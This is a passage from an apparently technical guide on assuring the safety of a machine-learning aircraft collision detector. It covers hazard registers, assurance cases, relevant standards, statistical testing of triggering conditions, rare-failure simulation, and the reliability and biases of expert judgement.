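0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01,

or one intruder in a hundred. An engineer who assumed that two such cameras fail independently would expect both to miss one intruder in 10,000. But if they are independent only within each condition, the rate is

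0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032,

or about one in 300. That is some thirty times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the glare. A radar that also missed one intruder in a hundred, but regardless of the sun, would bring the combined rate back to about one in 10,000.

Jones's argument therefore carries over to perception only if the sensors work differently from one another. Even then, a warhead is an easier case in some respects, because it is safe as long as nothing happens and each layer only has to block an unwanted event. A collision detector has to act correctly at the right moment, and if any sensor can raise the alarm, every added sensor also adds false alarms. Jones keeps software separate from the main safety arguments for warheads, which is impossible when the component is a neural network. Jones relies on reasoning and professional experience, and gives no data on how many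 unknown flaws such layers have stopped.

The argument seems strongest for failures that nobody can describe, such as a combination of pixels that makes the network overlook an aircraft. A radar receives no pixels, so the same combination cannot fool it. For known factors, the register can show which layers share a weakness, if engineers record which other layers each factor weakens. For example, a glider without a transponder, flying in front of a low sun, defeats the transponder equipment, the camera and possibly the pilot, which would leave the aircraft with none of its three layers of protection.

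### Accepting the risk

When a team decides to accept a factor, it needs to record a reason in the register that a later reader can check. For the low sun, the team might argue that the detector does no harm because the pilot would have missed the intruder anyway. This holds only if pilots look out as carefully with a detector as they did without one, which the team would have to list as an assumption.

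Calculating a factor's share of failures can also change whether accepting it seems reasonable. In the calculation above, glare affects only 2 per cent of encounters but causes about 80 per cent of the camera's misses, so a manager who accepts it as "a rare lighting condition" is accepting most of those misses.

It helps if the engineers who want to close the entry do not decide alone. Jones describes an arrangement in which one group makes the safety case, another challenges it independently, and a third weighs both and decides. A small company may not have three groups, but it can at least ask someone outside the project to challenge each acceptance.

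### From the register to the assurance case

An assurance case brings these decisions together in one argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS is a method for building the part of the case about the learned component. Its six stages run alongside development, and the low-sun entry is relevant to each.

| AMLAS stage | What the low-sun entry contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The hazard of a missed intruder, and the hours and sun angles in the ODD |
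| 2. Requirements | The performance that the detector must reach at each angle to the sun |
| 3. Data | The number and kind of glare images to collect |
| 4. Learning | A log of design choices meant to improve detection in glare |
| 5. Verification | Results on glare encounters that the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the camera and window, the monitor, and the response to an alarm |

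At each stage the team fills in a template for part of the argument. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Smaller claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports those.

The top claim is directly linked to an assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If the register lacks a factor, the requirements will probably lack it too, as will the data and the tests. The finished argument could then be complete in form but omit the factor that causes the accident.

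Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. When hospitals began using it, its developers encountered hazardous conditions they had not identified during design. In one, the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The developers returned to their original hazard analysis, and a team should likewise return to its register after a reopening event.

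People can evidently use AMLAS, since an independent team has applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians, and Hawkins, one of its developers, has applied it with others to wildfire alerts. It is less clear whether AMLAS makes systems safer, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating its effectiveness. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, add that it helps teams identify what they have to show but doesn't give detailed techniques for showing it, so teams still have to use judgement to set a pass mark for glare.

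### Unresolved factors as defeaters

In an assurance case, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, write defeaters as clauses beginning with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. A learned model's wind estimates are reliable, unless its training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings.

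An open entry in the factor register can easily be written as an exception to a safety claim, such as "the detector finds intruders in time for the pilot to avoid them, unless the sun is within 10 degrees of the intruder." Until the team deals with the entry, it can't justify making the claim without the exception.

Each action addresses the doubt differently. Good results on new glare images are evidence against the doubt. Narrowing the ODD changes the claim so that it no longer covers low sun. Adding a radar or a monitor shifts the claim from the detector to the whole system, which then has to find the intruder or respond safely. Accepting the risk leaves the doubt in place, and the safety case should state who accepted it and why.

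Gohar and colleagues warn that the search for defeaters is prone to confirmation bias because it relies on analysts' judgement. They propose a checklist with seven broad categories, including faulty logic and invalid evidence. They drew it from only six safety arguments in ten papers, so it surely has gaps. A register with a dissent field is another source of defeaters, written by people who had no need to defend the finished case. The fourth engineer's rating of 5 for the gliders would be a good entry to examine first.

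### What the standards require

Nine clauses of ISO 21448, covering everything from design to operation, end with "work products", the results a team has to document. These include the analysis of possible weaknesses and triggering conditions, the measures taken against them, and the evaluation of known scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the two work products are the validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk. The listed measures include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority, so most of the actions in the low-sun entry would fit. Cybersecurity is outside the standard's scope, so a team working on the railway drone would have to document the laser attack under another standard, but ISO 21448 does cover problems like the glinting rail.

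The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in production road vehicles, mainly machine learning. According to slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, it states that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk from AI are not possible. It therefore sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project must build for itself.

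Hawkins lists several of its binding requirements. Developers must trace each refined safety requirement either to a source, such as a higher-level requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the influencing factors, root causes and triggering conditions it addresses. They must justify why the requirements are adequate, and document the system's known weaknesses and the parts of the input space where these occur. If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the developers of the wider system. In the low-sun example, a perception team would have to report the 16 missed intruders to those developers.

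ISO 21448 has a clause on observing the system in operation after release and resolving the issues that arise. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 also has sections on collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. That re-evaluation could start from the register of flagged factors if each entry listed the events that would reopen it.

Neither document applies to aircraft. Cappi and colleagues describe an aviation counterpart, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in preparation in 2024 and would require developers to derive checkable data requirements from the ODD. In the meantime, a team building an aircraft detector can use the car makers' documentation practices, but following them does not certify the detector.

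## Testing the experts' list against data

In the example register, the entry for low sun is based on 40 recorded encounters with glare, and the detector missed the intruder in 16 of them. With so few encounters, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 26 and 55 per cent. The entry also doesn't show how many of the same aircraft the detector would have missed without the glare. Some of the 16 missed aircraft may have been small and far away, and so hard to detect in any light.

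### Turning a factor into a measurement

To find out whether a factor matters, engineers compare the false negative rate,

false negative rate = missed objects ÷ objects present = 1 − recall,

with and without the factor, and keep everything else the same. In a simulator, they can render each encounter twice, once with the sun close to the intruder and once with it well outside the picture. Suppose they do this for 1,000 encounters (the numbers are invented). The detector misses 30 intruders in both versions, 90 only with the glare and 10 only without it. The false negative rates are then 12 and 4 per cent. The difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

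Many factors vary in degree, and testing several levels of a factor is more useful than testing only with it present or absent. *SimD3* (2026), a set of simulated images for drone detection, includes weather such as snow at severities from 5 to 55 per cent. A team can use the results at each level to find where detection starts to fail and set the limit of the ODD accordingly.

Recordings avoid the simulator's errors, but engineers cannot repeat the same encounter under different sky conditions. Instead, they compare recordings that contain the factor with recordings that lack it but are similar in distance, aircraft type and cloud. They can only match conditions that someone has labelled, and there may be no recordings that contain the factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that large benchmarks of drone video show only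 clear air, so engineers cannot use them to measure the effect of fog.

### Results for the aircraft detector

Smyers and colleagues set most conditions in their simulator at random or in equal shares, so when one condition is compared, most of the others are roughly balanced. The "missed" column below gives false negative rates calculated from their published recall on 7,200 test images.

The last column comes from 8,640 simulated encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft manoeuvred. A near mid-air collision means that the two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Whenever the detector finds the intruder, the simulator sends the intruder's location to an avoidance program, which can tell the aircraft to climb or descend.

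| Condition | Missed aircraft (%) | Near mid-air collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Clear sky | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| High cirrus | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Scattered cloud | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Broken cloud | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Overcast | 8.0 | 13.8 |
| Stratus | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Palo Alto | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Boston | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Oshkosh | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Reno | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 15.6 | 15.7 |
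| King Air C90 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Under 150 m | 1.7 | not reported |
| 150 to 500 m | 4.0 | not reported |
| Over 500 m | 18.2 | not reported |
| Morning | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Midday | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Afternoon | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| Late afternoon | 10.3 | 14.9 |

Distance and aircraft type have the largest effects, and time of day has little effect. The researchers deliberately placed the Boeings farther away than the smaller aircraft, at about 600 metres on average compared with 400, so the gap between aircraft types would probably be even wider at equal distances.

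The surprising result for clear skies could be due to chance. The detector missed 9.5 per cent of aircraft in clear skies and about 7.7 per cent under the four kinds of cloud other than stratus, a difference of only about two standard errors. But clear skies also had the most near collisions in the separate simulated encounters, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect of stratus on the images is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

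The paper's recall figures for intruders below and above the camera's aircraft, 0.844 and 0.917, must contain an error. Each group makes up about half of the test images, so overall recall would be 0.881, not the reported 0.907. If the other figures are right, the detector missed about 10 per cent of the intruders below rather than 15.6 per cent. An engineer who relied on the table might then spend weeks on a problem with detecting aircraft against the ground that is smaller than the table suggests.

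A high miss rate on images did not always lead to more near collisions. The detector missed twice as many aircraft under stratus as under overcast skies, but the near-collision rates were almost the same. It missed hardly any Boeings, yet 14.1 per cent of encounters with them ended in a near collision. One possible reason is late detection, since the aircraft start four to five kilometres apart and hardly any test images show an intruder more than two kilometres away. The avoidance program may also fail even when it gets a good warning. Repeating the encounters with perfect detection would show how much each problem contributes, but the paper reports no such run.

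The published results also cover only one condition at a time. *AutoODD* (2025), which tests another aircraft detector on generated images, warns that some failures may appear only under particular combinations of conditions. The data of Smyers and colleagues has 288 combinations of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type, with about 25 test images for each. At the overall miss rate, the detector would miss two or three aircraft per combination, so only a drastic failure would stand out.

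Of the factors that Al-Shareefy and colleagues later added for this detector, only the distance to the intruder has a published result. Smyers and colleagues varied the pitch and roll of the camera's aircraft but did not report the results. They did not test birds, drones, military intruders, fog, humidity, raindrops, turbulence in cloud, the intruder's pitch and roll, or the sun's angle to the camera. Their study therefore can't show whether the factors without results were good additions.

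### Adding weather that a test set lacks

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a routine for filling such gaps. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of conditions the test set covers. If the test set falls short, they add images and run the model on them. If the model does worse than before, they take this as a sign that the new images are useful. They can repeat the process with other measures.

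Sahu and Carlan's first case study tested a stop-sign classifier on a German collection of traffic-sign images. It originally missed 3.33 per cent of the stop signs. None of the images contained snow, so they added artificial snow, and the same classifier then missed 32.6 per cent.

The other case study used a model that marks which pixels of an image show railway track and other parts of the scene. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 images, tested it on 1,000 and scored it by mean intersection over union (the overlap between the marked and correct areas, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes). The test images included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. Adding artificial fog to all of them lowered the score from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. Random noise, imitating a faulty sensor, lowered it from about 58 to about 5 per cent.

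Both studies found large weaknesses, but the measured size of those weaknesses depends on the artificial weather. Sahu and Carlan intended engineers to collect real images and used synthetic ones only because their resources were limited. They give no scale for the snow, so readers cannot relate the 32.6 per cent figure to a particular snowfall.

Worse performance is also an imperfect sign of a good test, because enough distortion makes any image difficult. In another trial, the researchers altered traffic-sign images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the original images had not. The classifier missed 98.33 per cent of the stop signs in these images. The result is weak evidence about safety unless similar images can occur on a road. Sahu and Carlan agree that someone has to check this for artificial inputs.

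### Looking for causes the experts left out

Researchers at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern looked for influences missing from an expert's list. They worked with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They started from a model that Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built from expert knowledge and recorded drives.

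The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of a complete scene is the product of the relevant entries:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ).

Two lidar experts drew a causal diagram in which they proposed three direct causes of a missed object, or false negative: truncation (part of the object lies outside the sensor's view), occlusion (something hides part of it) and reflection. Weather affects the road surface and the lighting, and these affect reflection. Including the false negative, the diagram has seven variables.

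The researchers filled in the tables by counting. Suppose 200 objects were largely hidden but not truncated, with no reflection, and the lidar system missed 60 of them. The table entry for a miss under those conditions would be 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3.

The data came from a car that drove mostly on motorways near Stuttgart, with four lidars on its roof and a neural network to process their output. The researchers divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned separate tables for each cell. The resulting maps showed fewer misses close to the car and more among largely hidden objects, as one would expect. They also showed slightly more misses in front of the car and to its right.

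These tables are based on little data. The study describes about 20,000 data instances, and its grid has 140 cells, so each cell has about 140 instances on average, spread across all the combinations of causes. Some cells showed abrupt zeros beside much higher values, and the experts asked for more data. Data is scarcest for rare conditions such as tunnel lighting, which may matter most for safety.

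The network was 72 to 76 per cent accurate in predicting whether the lidar system would miss an object, depending on which variable the researchers supplied. These figures are hard to judge because the researchers do not report how accurate it would have been to guess the same outcome every time. Occlusion, the condition with the clearest effect on the maps, gave the lowest accuracy.

In a follow-up paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) tested whether the experts' diagram is complete. They randomly assigned 80 per cent of the data to learning the tables and 20 per cent to testing them. For each test object, they looked up the network's probability for the observed outcome. They then calculated a p-value, roughly the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable.

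For example, the network might estimate a 2 per cent chance that the lidar system will miss a fully visible car, and the system might then miss it. If only 1 per cent of the training objects had outcomes that improbable, the p-value would be about 0.01, below the researchers' limit of 0.05. They flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects fell below the limit. One such object is enough to flag a scene with 12 objects, but a scene with 40 needs three.

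The test flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for experts to examine individually. The experts looked at 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and found at least one possible new condition in 33 and no new explanation in the other 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and named the vehicle's activity, labelling errors and cars loaded on a trailer less often.

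To check a suggested factor, the researchers added it to the network, relearned the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. A lower count means that fewer scenes are surprising under the new network.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
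| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) affects misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town affects misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The final network therefore has traffic density as a cause of both occlusion and missed objects. Some of the misses that seemed to come from occlusion in the original diagram may instead have come from other effects of heavy traffic.

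The percentages measure how well the network fits, not how many objects the lidar system misses. The 24.52 per cent fall does not mean that misses are 24.52 per cent more common in heavy traffic. The paper does not report miss rates by traffic level, so a team would still have to measure them before deciding what to do.

The improvement does not seem to come just from making the network more complicated, since adding vehicle activity made it worse. The comparison between motorway and town had too little town data, with 863 points against 199,645 from motorways. These figures also conflict with the paper's description of the dataset as about 20,000 instances. The paper did not test vehicle dimensions, although they came up as often as traffic density.

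Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes ordinary scenes in the training data and rare ones in the test data, which a random split does not ensure. The experts also knew the scenes they examined were unusual, and people asked to explain something unusual can often find a reason. Mixing in unflagged scenes without telling the experts would show how often they suggest new conditions when nothing is wrong.

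Even so, this is the most useful of these methods for a Black Swan analysis, because an expert can recognise a factor in a scene without having listed it beforehand. Applied to recorded flights, the method could flag a scene where the detection software loses a nearby glider in good light. An engineer looking at the images might then notice the other gliders circling beside it.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

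Suppose a team has a simulator and wants to know how often a particular serious failure occurs. If its probability is P, estimating P to within about 10 per cent by plain random sampling takes roughly

100 ÷ P

runs. For a failure with a probability of one in 100,000, that is ten million runs.

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for over two decades, needs far fewer. It places the failure at the end of a chain of less severe events, F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each of which contains the next, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

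P = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(F_L | F_{L−1}).

For the aircraft detector, the failure might be leaving an intruder undetected for 12 seconds on a collision course. In a hypothetical run, the engineers simulate 20,000 encounters, and a tenth of them leave the intruder undetected for at least 3 seconds. They keep those 2,000 and make small random changes to them, such as moving the sun or the intruder. They accept only changes that keep the undetected time at 3 seconds or more, using a sampling rule that preserves the relative frequency of the encounters. This gives them 20,000 new encounters.

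A tenth of these reach 6 seconds. The engineers repeat the procedure from there, and a tenth of the next set reach 8 seconds, then a tenth of the next reach 10. In the last set, 6,000 of the 20,000 reach 12 seconds, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000. The five sets take about 100,000 runs, while plain sampling would need more than three million. The engineers can choose each threshold from the results so far. As *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains, a step that is too rare brings back the original problem, and steps that are too likely make the chain too long.

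The method depends on a score that rises as failure approaches, here the number of seconds undetected. Before a sudden failure, the score may not rise. For example, two circling gliders may remain two tracks until their rectangles overlap enough to merge, with no earlier increase in undetected time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises substitute scores used with heuristic or learned searches as too inaccurate to reproduce failures. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners in the car industry report already using similar techniques, but consider scenarios with many variables a key limitation.

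*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from examples and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, so that known failures and normal inputs lie in different regions. A "ruler" then scores a new input by how close it is to the failures, for example by how far it lies along the line from the average normal input to the average failure.

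They tested this by adding small disturbances to images of handwritten digits and estimating how often a classifier changed its answer. The reference rate, calculated from a million disturbed copies of each image, averaged 0.403 per cent over 100 images. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402 and 0.403 per cent, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.964 per cent. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller, although it used about one and a half times as many model runs.

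This shows that a learned score can work, but the comparison has limits. The conventional version used settings from an earlier study, and Wang and colleagues attribute its overestimate to a badly chosen threshold. A failure rate of 0.4 per cent is also not very low, so plain sampling could estimate it to within 10 per cent in about 25,000 runs.

SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits how far it is likely to overestimate a failure's probability, but a safety team mainly needs a limit on underestimates. Under its assumptions, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the estimate is 20 or more times the true probability. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore suggests that the true value is probably above one in two million, but it does not rule out a true value of one in a thousand.

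### What someone has to supply first

All these techniques need a variable that someone has named or that the data already contain. Sahu and Carlan's railway images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. None of the images showed fog, but this did not lower the score because fog was not among the labels. Even full coverage of a list does not show whether the list is missing a factor.

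Bayesian networks depend less on the list, because traffic density was already in the recordings when the experts noticed it. But the test can only flag scenes that the car recorded, and drives on dry motorways will never reveal a problem with snow. Subset simulation can only vary what the simulator includes. SCARCE also needs labelled examples of the failure to learn its score, so it can help estimate how common a known kind of failure is but has nothing to learn from for a kind that nobody has seen. (Estimating how many unseen kinds remain is a separate statistical problem.)

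Each encounter simulated by Smyers and colleagues contains only one intruder, so no number of runs could reveal that the software merges two gliders into one track. Once a glider pilot describes the problem, the engineers can add a second aircraft to the simulator and measure how often the software merges the two.

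## How reliable expert judgement of rare events is

The aircraft could fly for years without anyone learning whether the engineers were right to give the smeared camera window a likelihood of 1. Researchers therefore usually assess experts' judgement by testing them on questions with known answers.

### Calibration

Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose an engineer estimates ten quantities, such as the distance at which a camera can no longer detect a glider, and gives each a range that is 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. On average, one of the ten true values should fall outside its range. The table shows how often a perfectly calibrated engineer would miss more than one, if the errors are independent.

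| True values outside their ranges | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |

Two misses mean little, but four suggest that the engineer's ranges are too narrow.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a test that a well-calibrated expert would fail only 5 per cent of the time. Some experts fail because they are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, and others because their estimates are consistently too high or too low. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the average of their central estimates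 was 533.

Testing judgements of rare events directly takes far more data. Suppose an engineer says that each of 50 conditions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision in the next year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability that none of them causes one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so after a year the engineer's estimates would probably look correct despite being too low by a factor of ten.

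### Weighting experts by their answers

In the 1980s the risk researcher Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that uses such tests. Analysts ask each expert the questions they need answered, plus about ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts know them or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the expert gives a central estimate, a low value and a high value. The truth should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value and the same chance of being above the high one.

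Each expert then gets two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly on the calibration questions. Informativeness is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The analysts weight each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores.

| Engineer | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
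|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 92.5% |
| B | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 7.4% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |

C's very narrow ranges hardly increase C's weight, because accuracy scores vary much more than informativeness scores. The usual version of the model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, and in at least 12 of them a single expert received all the weight.

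Weights that suit the calibration questions might still work badly on new ones. Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions of real interest, so they test the weights on calibration questions they have held back. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions, tested the combined estimates on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues added 16 more studies and found that it did better in 42 of the 49.

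The improvement came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. Informativeness was about twice as high with performance weights, which roughly halves the width of a range. A team looking for rare disasters has less reason than most users to accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for narrower ranges, because its most dangerous mistake is a range that wrongly excludes a severe outcome.

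Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, using a coin as an example. One expert says the probability of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail and tries to predict it, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined probability of tails drops to 0.32. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the combined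 probability of heads to 0.32.

The objection is sound, but their own test has weaknesses too. With ten calibration questions, each split leaves only two for testing. Weights can also change drastically between splits. In a study of ice sheets, eight experts received weight on at least one split, and seven of them received none on some splits and all of it on others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not the weights of any particular panel. Cooke is also an author of both reviews.

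Some experts may also score well only by luck. To check this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 per cent of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

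In a Black Swan analysis, the choice of calibration questions strongly affects how much weight each expert's judgement gets. Questions about camera optics would give most of the weight to a perception engineer, and questions about soaring flight would give it to the glider pilot. Neither set would test whether an expert notices a factor that everyone else has missed.

Teams can get much of the benefit without any calibration questions by averaging the experts' full probability distributions instead of the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of central estimates had errors 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted combination of the full distributions, and 1.65 times as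 large as those from performance weighting. These ratios are error reductions of about 32 and 39 per cent, although the paper describes the second as 65 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions.

### Delphi rounds and a hundred points

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

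Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how much harm a risk might cause in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With a single score, an expert who expected minor harm but saw a small chance of catastrophe could have recorded only one of the two.

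Three of the risks show what the points add. These are the results if organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |

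The three would rank equally by average severity, but the experts gave a lower probability to a catastrophe from competitive dynamics. The intervals overlap, so this difference may be noise.

The aircraft team could use the same format. Suppose an engineer gives false alarms from birds 84 points on level 1 and 16 on level 2, and gives the smeared window 96 points on level 1 and 4 on level 5. Both factors have an average level of 1.16, but only the window has points on level 5. A team looking for black swans could rank its factors by their level 5 points.

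Experts who spread points can still be poorly calibrated, overestimating rare disasters as well as dismissing them. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2030, and nobody can check most of those figures yet. Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than other experts. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

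The study also cannot show whether the rounds improved anyone's judgement, because it had no comparison group that answered again without feedback. In the later rounds, the survey form was pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but may have encouraged experts to leave them unchanged.

### Two teams and the same missing failure

In 2009 two hospital teams in the same English health trust separately used failure mode and effects analysis to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' results with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years.

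Both teams mapped the same main steps in the process, and these matched what a researcher saw on the wards. But neither team listed a patient missing a dose, although this was the most commonly reported failure. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the remaining nine were missed doses, and in the other two a doctor had prescribed the wrong route for the drug.

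Two teams working independently can therefore miss the same failure, even a common one. A missed dose may be easy to overlook when a team works through a process step by step, because the failure is a step that doesn't happen. The guide word "no" would have prompted both teams to consider it.

The teams also rated the failures as more frequent and more harmful than the hospital staff who reported similar incidents did. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may still have been right, because staff don't report every incident, and a report describes what happened to one patient, not the worst that could have happened.

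Even members of the same team can disagree widely. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 possible failures and sent them to colleagues, who scored each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. For 17 of the 34 failures, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points. The team then met and agreed on final scores.

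### Biases and their remedies

Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without several major causes, so their figure for "other" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

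This is a serious problem for a factor register, because a list that looks complete makes people less likely to think of what it lacks. Adding a row for "other factors" will not help much if everyone scores it too low. A checklist helps only with the factors on it. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. Groups at a radiotherapy training event, described in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, had little time for discussion and mainly listed common failures from routine work.

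Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever number or idea comes first. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it had stopped at 65.

A first list of hazards could have a similar effect. At the radiotherapy centre, the team removed two of the 34 failures on the facilitator's list and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from the original list. This may just mean that the facilitator's list was good. The centre could have checked by asking some of the team to write their own lists before seeing it. Neither the radiotherapy study nor the hospital study tested whether writing separate lists first leads to better ones.

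People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An article on hazard analysis from AIChE (2024) describes a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. Many guessed "numbers rising by two" or something similar, and kept proposing sequences that fitted their guess. The actual rule was any rising numbers, which they could have discovered by trying 1, 2, 7. Engineers would make the same mistake with the smeared window if they tested it only on aircraft that drift across the picture, and never on one on a collision course.

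The article suggests that teams should judge an event's severity before its likelihood, so that they don't stop discussing it just because it seems very unlikely. This seems sensible, but the article gives no evidence that it works.

Pressure to agree can lead people to give answers they know are wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave that wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made the mistake. When one actor gave the correct answer, far fewer participants followed the majority.

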